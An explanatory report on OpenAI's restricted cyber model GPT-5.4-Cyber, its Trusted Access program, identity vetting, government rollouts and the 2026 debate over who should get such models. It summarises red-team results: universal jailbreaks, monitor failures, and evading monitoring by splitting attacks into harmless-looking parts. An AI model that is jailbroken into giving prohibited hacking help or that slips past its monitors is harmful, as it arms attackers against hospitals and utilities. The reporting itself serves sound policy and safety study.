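The chance of admitting at least one bad actor grows with the size of the program. For example, if each approved account independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of belonging to a bad actor, the chance of having admitted at least one is about 14% with 300 accounts and about 92% with 5,000. A program for thousands of people will therefore probably admit some bad actors, so it needs to limit what each can do. OpenAI's tiers fit that reasoning, because the largest group received only models that still had their trained refusals.

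Verification may also deter misuse, since a user who has provided ID has more to lose than an anonymous one. OpenAI relies on monitoring for people who are not deterred, but the red-teaming results in the system card show that a skilled user could get past the monitor it was using at the start of the year.

In one exercise, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, prompts that would reliably get prohibited answers to all six sample requests. They found six that worked completely and 14 that worked on at least four requests. In another exercise, testers spent 2,151 hours and found 132 confirmed cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. AISI took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that succeeded on 78% of its test requests, with up to 200 tries per request.

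Two hundred attempts from an ordinary account would give OpenAI plenty of chances to notice it. The same attempts might look less suspicious from a verified penetration tester, whose normal work also triggers the monitor. OpenAI tested earlier versions of the model and monitor and said it would fix the gaps, so these results don't measure the safeguards on GPT-5.4-Cyber. But they suggest that monitoring alone may not be enough to stop a bad actor with trusted access.

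Monitoring is weakened further when an attacker splits an attack into harmless-looking parts, the risk that OpenAI called "under-studied". Verifying identity helps a little, because OpenAI can connect requests that one person makes over several weeks. It helps less if several people divide the work among their accounts, and less still under ZDR if the automated checks process each request separately. In August, OpenAI listed coordination between accounts among the risks that a single interaction may not reveal.

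### Stolen, shared and replacement accounts

An attacker who can't get approved might take over an approved user's account. To prevent this, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on April 30, required individual TAC members who used the company's "most cyber capable and permissive models" to turn on a stricter login setting starting June 1. OpenAI did not list the models, but GPT-5.4-Cyber fits the description.

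The setting replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys. Phishing works by getting people to type their passwords into a fake login page. With a passkey, the user's device proves to the real website that it holds a secret without sending the secret, so a fake page can't collect it. The setting also alerts users to new logins and ends sessions sooner, in case someone gets control of a device that is already signed in.

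It also turns off account recovery by email and text message, because an attacker might control the user's inbox or phone number. The drawback is that OpenAI's support staff can't restore the account of someone who loses every key and recovery code.

Organizations had the easier option of attesting that their single sign-on system, which employees use to log in to all their work software, already used phishing-resistant authentication. OpenAI accepted this attestation without checking it, though a large company would risk losing its access by lying.

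OpenAI soon tightened the rule for individual members by requiring a hardware-backed passkey. A suitable hardware key holds a credential that nobody can copy, whereas a passkey saved in software can sync between a user's devices. Biometric Update and Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* gave September 1 as the start date, but OpenAI later gave existing users until October 1. Yubico has an interest in the requirement because it sells hardware keys and offered them to OpenAI's users at a discount.

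A hardware key also makes an account harder to share, but a user can still choose to hand over the key. To address this, OpenAI bans selling or sharing access and monitors how accounts behave.

Someone OpenAI has banned may return under another identity. An ID requirement makes this harder, because the person needs another convincing document or another person's help, not just a new email account. But the requirement depends on Persona and OpenAI recognizing the deception, and verification sometimes goes wrong. By November, OpenAI had apologized for a technical error in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to apply again, but didn't say whether any had been approved wrongly.

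### What applicants give Persona

Persona had attracted criticism two months before the April announcement. On February 16, three security researchers reported finding files from its website's code openly available on a server whose address suggested government use. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) put the number at 2,456. The code described 269 possible checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage. Malwarebytes also wrote that Persona could keep names, faces, ID numbers, phone numbers and device details for up to three years.

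Persona disputed much of the alarm. In the company's *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026) wrote that it shut down the site within an hour of learning of the report and that no customer data was affected. Persona told Malwarebytes that no customer used all 269 checks and that its customers controlled how long it kept data. Its chief executive, Rick Song, told Fortune that the files contained code already on users' devices (Gioino, 2026, *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*).

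The incident does not show that Persona lost anyone's ID or approved the wrong people. Gioino described a more serious case from 2025, when hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of the chat service Discord through a different contractor. Any company that collects IDs takes on that risk, and a list of people with access to a powerful hacking model would interest spies as well as thieves.

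If Persona's customers control retention, TAC applicants need to know how long OpenAI has chosen to have their documents kept. OpenAI's April announcement did not specify this or which checks Persona would run. These details matter particularly to security researchers who work under pseudonyms. One of the people who found the files, who uses the name vmfunc in *the watchers, pt. 2*, would have to give Persona a real name to join TAC.

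### Who had trouble getting in

Some people who were willing to give their names still could not join. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reported passing Persona's check but not getting access. Support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the program did not allow retries or appeals. OpenAI later said that some applicants might get another attempt, but its support staff still could not change a decision or explain the checks behind it.

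Another user, a member since mid-April, had trouble with the login rule. They wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* that the stricter login setting was not available for their work email address. Support suggested a personal account, so the user created one and passed Persona's check again, but OpenAI rejected the new account. Two posts can't show how often this happened. But applying the same criteria to everyone by machine is not enough to make a decision fair if nobody can explain or correct it.

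Location was another barrier. According to OpenAI's November guidance, the program isn't available in every region, and Yubico reported that OpenAI was tightening restrictions on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions". OpenAI has reason to be careful in countries whose governments might pressure researchers to share access. But hospitals and water companies in those countries use much of the same software and face many of the same attackers. A blanket restriction is also a crude way to judge researchers, because it relies on where they live instead of evidence about them.

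Independent researchers could ask for access to GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, since OpenAI named researchers among the first groups it would admit. But by November, OpenAI accepted applications for its top tier only from businesses and other organizations, though a few individuals had access as an exception. Individuals could apply for the lower tier if they were at least 18, had an eligible paid plan and owned a hardware key.

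Willison saw little difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches from the start. He wrote that the process didn't feel "particularly different" from Project Glasswing, because OpenAI's best security tools still required a separate application. His comparison had some merit for GPT-5.4-Cyber, since both companies decided privately who was suitable. But OpenAI let people ask for the model without an invitation.

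## April 16 to 22, 2026: the first companies, government testers and the Washington demonstration

Two days after releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI named 17 companies that had "signed up to support" TAC. It also named four security firms that would receive grants and two government institutes that had the model for testing. The following week, it demonstrated the model to US officials and began briefing allied governments.

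### The first companies

OpenAI listed the 17 companies alphabetically. Sorted by kind, they were:

- Banks and investment firms: Bank of America, BlackRock, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and US Bank
- Security vendors: CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and iVerify, which protects mobile phones
- Cloud, network and chip companies: Cloudflare, Oracle, Cisco and Nvidia
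- A research and testing firm: SpecterOps, which simulates attacks on its clients' networks

Nearly half of the first companies were financial firms, which have strong reasons to improve their defenses but face strict internal controls and regulators when they adopt new technology. Tarre (2026) suggested in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* that joining might let such firms influence the rules for AI security tools before the tools become routine. OpenAI expected to learn from the companies' use and improve its safeguards.

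Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks were also launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so OpenAI's program gave them a second source of AI security tools.

OpenAI wrote that the program should also serve public institutions, nonprofits and smaller teams with few security resources. None of the 17 participants it named was a hospital, a water utility or a local government, so the list is no evidence that the program was reaching small defenders in April. The list also doesn't show that OpenAI had turned such applicants away, since the company named only some early participants and had an obvious interest in naming famous ones.

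Joining TAC did not by itself bring access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, and OpenAI did not say which of the 17 on the list had received the model. Some companies had it by April 22. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reported that most companies with access to it or to Claude Mythos Preview were searching their internal systems for exploitable flaws, but did not name the companies.

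### The first grants

The four grant recipients were separate from the 17 companies. They would share in the $10 million in API credits that OpenAI had promised in February, so the April announcement named recipients but added no funding. OpenAI did not say how much each firm would get.

Socket and Semgrep work on software supply chain security. The file-sharing program in the earlier examples probably includes code that its programmer didn't write. The part that compresses files, for instance, may be a free component that thousands of other programs also use. If an attacker adds malicious code to that component, every program that includes the new version is at risk. Socket looks for signs of such tampering in open-source components, and Semgrep scans source code for risky patterns.

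The other two recipients, Calif and Trail of Bits, pair AI models with human vulnerability researchers. Such researchers can check whether a flaw a model reports is real and worth fixing, which matters to open-source maintainers who have little time for false reports.

OpenAI made the grants because many software teams have nobody on duty when someone discloses a flaw on a Friday night. Grants to specialists help these teams indirectly, because fixing a flaw in a shared component protects everyone who installs the update. Trail of Bits continued this work in June, when it and OpenAI founded Patch the Planet, which pays security researchers to help open-source projects fix flaws. Calif joined as a collaborator. The first five-day effort found hundreds of issues for review and led to dozens of accepted patches.

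### What the government testers received

OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and to AISI, the UK institute that had tested Mythos Preview. OpenAI wanted them to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities and safeguards.

The institutes could compare GPT-5.4-Cyber with GPT-5.4 to find out whether fine-tuning had made the model more skilled or only less likely to refuse requests. Testing the safeguards would mean checking whether a user could get the model to help with plainly harmful work. AISI had already tested GPT-5.3-Codex this way.

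Neither institute appears to have published any results for GPT-5.4-Cyber, though the UK AI Security Institute released results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, and CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. A similar report on GPT-5.4-Cyber would have helped companies decide whether to apply.

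The institutes may have reported privately to OpenAI or their governments. They may also have switched quickly to GPT-5.5, which came out about a week after OpenAI announced their access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. Either way, the public has no independent measurement of what GPT-5.4-Cyber could do or how well its safeguards worked.

OpenAI also did not say whether the institutes had tested GPT-5.4-Cyber before its release. In June, however, it wrote that CAISI had worked with it to test the next models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, before deployment.

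### The Washington demonstration

CAISI had the model only for testing. On April 14, OpenAI was not offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US agencies to defend government networks. Axios reported that the company was in discussions with them and would decide on access through its own governance and safety reviews.

On April 21, OpenAI demonstrated the model in Washington to about 50 cyber defense practitioners from across the federal government, most of whom oversaw day-to-day security work. Many agencies depend on old systems that are difficult to secure and patch, so they would benefit from faster ways of finding severe flaws.

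Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the audience that the company's approach would let more organizations use advanced AI tools, and gave local water utilities as an example. Utilities could use OpenAI's general models without qualifying for the permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber, so his example does not show that they would get it.

Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company hoped to work with departments to choose the most important uses. She also wanted channels for sectors to share information about threats. For instance, a bank that detects a new kind of attack could warn a power company before the same attackers reach it.

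An unnamed source told Axios that government agencies that applied would go through the same vetting as commercial customers. Reuters could not independently verify the Axios report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

Baker later confirmed part of the account on the record. She told CNN that OpenAI had recently held a hands-on workshop in Washington for White House officials and staff from Homeland Security, the Pentagon and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* does not give the workshop's date, but it was probably the April 21 event.

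The demonstration did not itself give agencies access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. By the end of April, OpenAI had opened TAC to vetted government bodies at every level, a commitment it repeated in its action plan. But Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026) reported that the model starting to reach the federal government was the successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which may therefore have replaced GPT-5.4-Cyber before many agencies finished vetting. CAISI appears to be the only federal body that OpenAI has named as a recipient of GPT-5.4-Cyber.

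### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

OpenAI was approaching the government while its main rival was in a legal fight with it. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, describes what followed:

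- February 24: Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept such a term within three days.
- February 26: Anthropic refused.
- March 3: Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk" in Pentagon systems.
- March 6: The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The government also told other federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon after the talks with Anthropic broke down. According to Goodmans' *OpenAI and US Department of Defense Agree to Terms for AI Deployment*, the agreement let the military use OpenAI's systems in classified settings, with some limits on their use.

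The dispute made it harder for Anthropic to offer Mythos Preview to US agencies, but at least two federal organizations had access in April. Axios reported that the National Security Agency was testing the model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose leadership was removing Anthropic's products at the time. A judge had issued an injunction against the designation and the wider order to agencies, and the government planned to appeal.

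This gave OpenAI an opening, but there is little evidence that it won cybersecurity customers as a result. Nextgov/FCW reported that the State Department had replaced Claude with an OpenAI model, but that model was GPT-4.1, for the department's internal AI system. OpenAI had also planned TAC before the Pentagon's designation.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. The majority found "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also said the ruling conflicted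 with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation.

By November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

### The Five Eyes countries

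In the week of the Washington event, OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) so that they could go through vetting and sign up for GPT-5.4-Cyber, Axios reported. A briefing does not mean that a government applied, passed vetting or used the model, and the later record differs by country.

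| Country | April 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Demonstration in Washington; CAISI had the model for testing | OpenAI opened TAC to vetted bodies at every level of government |
| Canada | Among the countries due for briefings | Joined OpenAI's government access program by late May |
| Australia | Among the countries due for briefings | Had a TAC partnership with OpenAI by June 22 |
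| United Kingdom | AISI had the model for testing | OpenAI described a partnership on testing and evaluation, separate from its list of access partners |
| New Zealand | Among the countries due for briefings | Not on OpenAI's June list of partners |

Even a partnership doesn't show which agencies used OpenAI's models, or whether any used GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told reporters in Seoul on May 27 that governments in the program would always get the latest models, not a specific one. By then the latest cyber model was GPT-5.5-Cyber.

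Baker demonstrated the models on May 18 to several ministries and agencies in South Korea, which is outside the Five Eyes. Kwon met a vice minister on May 26 to formalize cooperation, and OpenAI announced the next day that South Korea and Japan were joining its government program. Even then, South Korean institutions had to complete an authorization process before they could use the tools, DigitalToday reported.

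By that time, OpenAI also had a separate procedure for governments, under a program it called Government Trusted Access for Cyber. Kwon said this was because public institutions often have different requirements. In April, OpenAI had reportedly planned to vet governments and companies in the same way. It did not explain whether the new procedure was stricter or merely suited to public institutions.

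Canada and Australia, two of the United States' closest intelligence partners, could get Anthropic's model despite the Pentagon's designation, so they did not have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. In early June, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, confirmed that his government had joined Project Glasswing and could use Mythos through its cyber security center, Global News reported. Australia's signals intelligence agency welcomed Anthropic's decision to include the Australian government, according to Information Age.

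### US states

Axios also reported in April that OpenAI was working with state governments to give them access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios named no states, and OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed later that any state used the model.

States got more definite offers in September, for newer models. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI had offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free API credits, along with access to its cyber models and technical help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says teams used this support to review code and system settings and develop patches while the water systems kept running. The company also announced a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares threat warnings among thousands of public bodies. The pilot combined model access with training, which a small water utility may need as much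 as the model.

A week later, OpenAI promised in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) to approve every verified federal, state, local and tribal government body for Daybreak Blue, the lower access tier of its renamed program, at half the usual price. Blue provides OpenAI's general models for common defensive work. Government bodies that wanted the specialized cyber models, the successors to GPT-5.4-Cyber, still had to request the higher tier and pay the standard price.

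## April 29, 2026: OpenAI's action plan for cyber defense

Two weeks after releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI published *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, a nine-page plan that explains why the company wants many defenders to have such models. OpenAI's Sasha Baker introduced the plan, which drew on conversations with security experts in government and large companies. Its five pillars cover OpenAI's own products and what the company wants from governments and other AI developers.

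### The argument for moving quickly

OpenAI's case rests on four premises:

1. Models with strong hacking skills will spread. Techniques travel, competitors adapt and open-source models improve, so a few American companies will not keep their lead for long.
2. Attackers will not wait for the best models. Criminal groups will use whatever they can get.
3. Mid-tier models already help attackers write phishing messages, scout targets and develop malware.
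4. Defenders start from a weak position, with aging systems, inconsistent patching and flaws in widely shared open-source code.

OpenAI concludes that the United States and its allies should equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. Its approach, which it calls "controlled acceleration", is to get advanced models to defenders quickly while keeping enough vetting and monitoring to catch misuse.

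OpenAI rejects two alternatives in the plan. One is unrestricted release, which would give attackers the same permissive models as defenders. The other is limiting the models to a few selected organizations, which would leave out most of the governments, utilities and companies that have systems to protect. The second alternative closely resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing, though the plan does not name Anthropic.

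The first premise does not settle which company is right, because Anthropic accepted it too but chose to start with a small group of software makers. Such a group can protect many people. If the maker of the file-sharing program finds the missing check, its patch protects every hospital that installs it, and the hospitals don't need their own model. Wider access matters more for flaws that only the hospital can find, such as a badly configured server or a program written for its own use. The plan does not estimate how much of the risk comes from each kind of flaw.

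The third premise also applies to defenders, because a mid-tier model that can help a criminal scout a target can also help the target's owner do so. Many defenders could therefore start without waiting for OpenAI's approval. In May, OpenAI recommended its general-purpose model with TAC, not the Cyber model, as the starting point for most security work.

### How far open-weight models trail

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the first premise in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The study compared two Chinese open-weight models with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. To estimate how far each open model lagged, it identified the earlier closed model with matching results.

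One measure was the average success rate on 70 separate tasks, ranging in difficulty from technical beginner to expert, with five attempts per task for each model. The other was progress through "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI had used to test Claude Mythos Preview.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on separate tasks | Lag | Result on the network attack | Lag |
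|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's overall estimate was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate slightly favors DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the network attack than a closed model released seven months earlier that was not among the best at the time. AISI gave the network results less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

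Open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although repeated attempts help little if the model keeps getting stuck at the same step.

A week or so later came a test of a stronger model, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, but reports these results:

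| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Exploits that ran the attacker's own code | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in Chrome's V8 component and measures how far it gets toward a complete exploit. Kimi K3 made progress on some of the 41 flaws but never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code. It did better on the network attack, finishing the sequence in one of ten attempts. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps in AISI's earlier test with the same token limit, so Kimi K3 was roughly five months behind on that test.

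The premise therefore holds up well for general hacking skill but less well for writing exploits, the skill that most worried Anthropic. If the lag of 4 to 7 months applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warned against that kind of forecast because its results did not show whether open models would repeat April's large jumps. By late November, AISI had listed no newer study of the gap.

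For an attacker, the practical gap is smaller than the measured one. The institutes tested the US models with their external safeguards off, but the public uses them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, and DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused but complied when AISI asked again. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, TechInformed reported, so anyone with enough computing power can run it without the company monitoring them.

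The security expert Bruce Schneier came to a similar view after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. His Schneier on Security post *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* argues that nothing in the incident was exclusive to OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models.

A lag of a few months is a good reason to hurry, but it also means that restricting a model gives defenders a few months. How much they gain depends on how quickly they can patch. A cloud company might fix its most serious flaws in that time, while a hospital whose scanners run on an unsupported operating system might need years to replace them.

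### Commitments and aims in the five pillars

Much of the plan describes what OpenAI wants to happen. The table separates those aims from the steps OpenAI said it was taking or would take.

| Pillar | Commitments | Aims |
|---|---|---|
| Wider access for defenders | Expand TAC to government users; give priority to companies that protect many others, starting with finance | Reach small operators through intermediaries; extend access to allies over time |
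| Coordination with government and industry | None with a date | A shared view of the threat, faster exchange of intelligence, a government-led hub for responding in real time |
| Security of the models | Tighter internal access, more monitoring, outside tests of OpenAI's defenses, a wider partnership with Microsoft | A safer open-source supply chain |
| Visibility and control after release | Keep default safeguards for general users; review activity after the fact as well as in real time | Obligations that rise with a model's power, and monitoring that also respects privacy |
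| Tools for ordinary users | New security features for ChatGPT accounts | Simpler guidance for families, older people and small businesses |

The second pillar has the fewest commitments because most of it depends on the government and other companies. OpenAI wanted the government to create a hub where AI companies and cloud providers could share warnings and act on them together. It also wanted AI developers to tell one another about abuse through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This could help because an attacker who spreads a campaign across several companies' models may look harmless to each company.

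The third pillar aims to keep outsiders and disloyal employees from obtaining a model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy. OpenAI also wanted to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The first pillar makes distillation harder to prevent, because every approved account gives someone another way to collect outputs. The plan does not address OpenAI's own models as a source of intrusions, a risk that the Hugging Face attack exposed less than three months later.

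In the fifth pillar, OpenAI reported that people send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. ChatGPT has over 900 million weekly users, so that is about one message a month for every 60 users. OpenAI did not report how often ChatGPT's answers were right.

### How OpenAI can withdraw access

Customers use GPT-5.4-Cyber on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI can change its mind about a customer after approving them. The plan lists these responses to rising risk or abuse:

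- Stricter blocking, so that monitors stop requests they previously let through.
- Lower quotas, which slow down someone who is attacking many targets.
- Reauthentication, which makes users prove again who they are.
- A lower access tier, for example GPT-5.4 with TAC in place of GPT-5.4-Cyber.
- Removal from the program.

It also mentions "account-level friction" without defining it.

If a penetration tester's account suddenly starts probing hospitals in another country, the tester may have a new client, or a thief may have taken over the account. OpenAI could immediately cut the account's quota to limit the damage and ask the user to log in again with a security key. If the login confirms that the user is the tester, OpenAI could move the account to a lower tier until it sees proof of permission to test the hospitals.

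These measures work only if OpenAI notices the problem, and they can't recover an exploit that the user has already saved. As a backup, OpenAI compares activity with intelligence about known attackers to find malicious or stolen accounts. AISI points out that the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses such options once people have downloaded copies.

The plan does not specify what evidence would lead to each response or how a customer could appeal. A mistaken downgrade during an attack could seriously hinder a security team. OpenAI might also tighten its default settings because the general threat has grown, which would affect customers who had done nothing wrong. TechInformed compared participation to holding privileged access under monitoring, and advised companies' security and legal teams to expect something quite different from an ordinary software purchase.

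### Reaching small hospitals and water utilities

OpenAI acknowledged that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities can't operate advanced cyber models themselves. It planned to reach them through security vendors, organizations that serve one sector, programs supported by CISA (the US cyber defense agency) and managed security service providers (companies that run security for many clients).

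A small hospital with two computer technicians might hire such a provider. The provider's analysts would examine the hospital's file-sharing server with the model, discard false alarms and tell the technicians what to change. OpenAI would vet one provider instead of a hundred hospitals, and the hospital would get help from people who can interpret the results.

The arrangement also concentrates risk, because someone who breaks into the provider may be able to reach all its clients. TechInformed cited a 2026 report on managed service providers by the security company Guardz, in which abuse of remote-management tools was the largest campaign against computers, with 26% of detections. Providers use these tools to maintain clients' machines. The figure shows that attackers already value such tools, but it doesn't measure theft of AI access.

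OpenAI's ban on reselling access or extending it to customers limited this route, because a provider had to run the model itself. On September 3, OpenAI announced more than 35 partner products and services that included its cyber models. But it described them as tools for enterprises, and a rural water utility may not own any of them.

The same day, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical help for defenders with few resources, and aimed for them to use it within six months. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) noted that such organizations have long lacked money, staff and time for security. Subsidized models address the lack of money, but staff still have to check the models' findings and install the fixes.

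The pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, also announced that day, most closely matches the plan. The Center for Internet Security (2026), the nonprofit that runs the sharing center, said the pilot would include organizations of different sizes, regions and levels of security experience. Participants will use OpenAI's technology to find and rank problems, and the nonprofit will publish guidance and lessons learned. Its technology chief, Brian Calkin, said AI "has the potential to be a game changer" for these defenders and that the pilot was a way to learn how it could help.

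### Which promises OpenAI kept

The plan used the phrase "in the coming days" for both the expansion of TAC and account security. On April 30, chief executive Sam Altman promised in a post quoted by Neowin (2026) that GPT-5.5-Cyber would start reaching critical defenders "in the next few days".

| Promise | First result | Days after the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Security features for ChatGPT accounts | April 30: Advanced Account Security | 1 |
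| TAC for governments at every level | About April 30: applications open to vetted bodies | About 1 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber for critical defenders | May 7: limited preview | 8 |
| More access through industry | May 7: work with more security vendors | 8 |
| Access for allies, "over time" | By May 12: offer to the European Union | 13 |
| Small operators through intermediaries | September 3: pilot with the sharing center | 127 |

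OpenAI kept the account-security promise most clearly. The new setting was optional for most people and aimed at people in particular danger, such as journalists and political dissidents. It made logins stricter, and OpenAI would not train its models on conversations from accounts that used it.

It also kept the promise to governments, but only to the extent that they could apply. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* noted that OpenAI had not specified which governments it would include. In September, OpenAI gave US bodies a firmer commitment by including its promise of lower-tier access in a 27-month agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. The agreement runs until December 31, 2028.

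The May 7 post showed some expansion in industry. Snyk, a software security company that was not among the 17 participants named in April, said it was using TAC and GPT-5.5. OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber available to defenders of critical infrastructure a week after Altman's post, which reasonably fits his timeline of "the next few days".

OpenAI took longest to carry out its promise to small operators. It may have reached some of them earlier through vendors, and in the summer it offered emergency help after attacks on US water systems. But the September pilot appears to be its first program with a named intermediary for small public bodies, and it came more than four months after the plan listed this among the changes for the coming days.

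Allied access had no deadline. The offer to the European Union covered EU institutions, governments, cybersecurity authorities and businesses. On September 23, OpenAI offered Ukraine the program, by then renamed Daybreak, to defend civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team had handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025.

### Official responses and OpenAI's commercial interest

The European Commission welcomed the offer, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI offers EU early access to its cyber security model* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the Commission's spokesman said access would let it "follow deployment of the model very closely" and that talks with Anthropic had not reached the same stage.

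The White House's national cyber director met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and major banks in Washington around the time of the plan. Baker told CNN that OpenAI would take "some guidance from the White House" on how AI companies should contribute. Gold reported that she also said the company did not want to be the only one deciding who gets its tools. Under TAC, however, OpenAI still decided each application.

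OpenAI would also profit if governments accepted its argument, because it sells access to the models that its plan recommends spreading. Axios observed in June that selective access lets OpenAI and Anthropic restrict dangerous capabilities and still earn money from them, while both companies consider going public. The discounts may also serve a commercial purpose, because a US agency that starts with half-price Daybreak Blue may later pay full price for Daybreak Red.

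In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that AI companies have reasons to invest in defense, including their reputations and the safety of software they use themselves, but only up to a point. Companies want to limit their liability, whereas the public needs the whole country secured. They think the federal government should lead, and they criticize it for cutting resources at CISA and leaving companies to fill the gap.

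The best reply to the objection is that people with no models to sell accept the premise OpenAI's argument most depends on. AISI independently measured the short lag. Ji and Lohn also expect other developers to catch up, and they consider investment in defense the only long-term solution. They go beyond the evidence when they cite early research that GLM-5.2 might equal the latest American models, since AISI found in its tests that it was 4 to 7 months behind.

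This reply supports spending more on defense, but not necessarily OpenAI's way of doing it. Ji and Lohn believe that finding flaws and writing patches is easier than making sure the patches work and installing them on fragile, understaffed systems that can't be switched off. If they are right, a water utility may need another engineer more than it needs a permissive model. OpenAI has an interest in recommending the model, so the number of flaws that small operators fix in the September pilot would be better evidence than the number the models find.

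## April and May 2026: the dispute over who should get such models

OpenAI's plan became part of an argument that began when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. Companies, security researchers and officials took four main positions on who should be able to use a model with strong hacking skills.

### Four positions

Anthropic wanted to begin with a small group of partners that it chose itself. In its May 22 update on Project Glasswing, it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. It planned to work with the US and allied governments to add partners, and to release such models to the public once it had much stronger safeguards.

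OpenAI wanted to admit anyone who could show they were a legitimate defender, using criteria it hoped to automate. Pesoli, a researcher at a security company, and two co-authors favor a similar middle course. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that if only a few organizations can run a model, outsiders can't measure its false alarms or the work it creates for others. Verified access lets more people publish such measurements.

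Others wanted defenders to have capable models without a company's permission. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) recommends open models and tools, which a hospital can inspect, adapt and run on its own computers without sending sensitive data elsewhere. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in the outcome. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, objects to stricter release rules, more guardrails and sending security questions to weaker models. Saxe worries that these measures affect how freely startups and independent researchers can develop new defenses.

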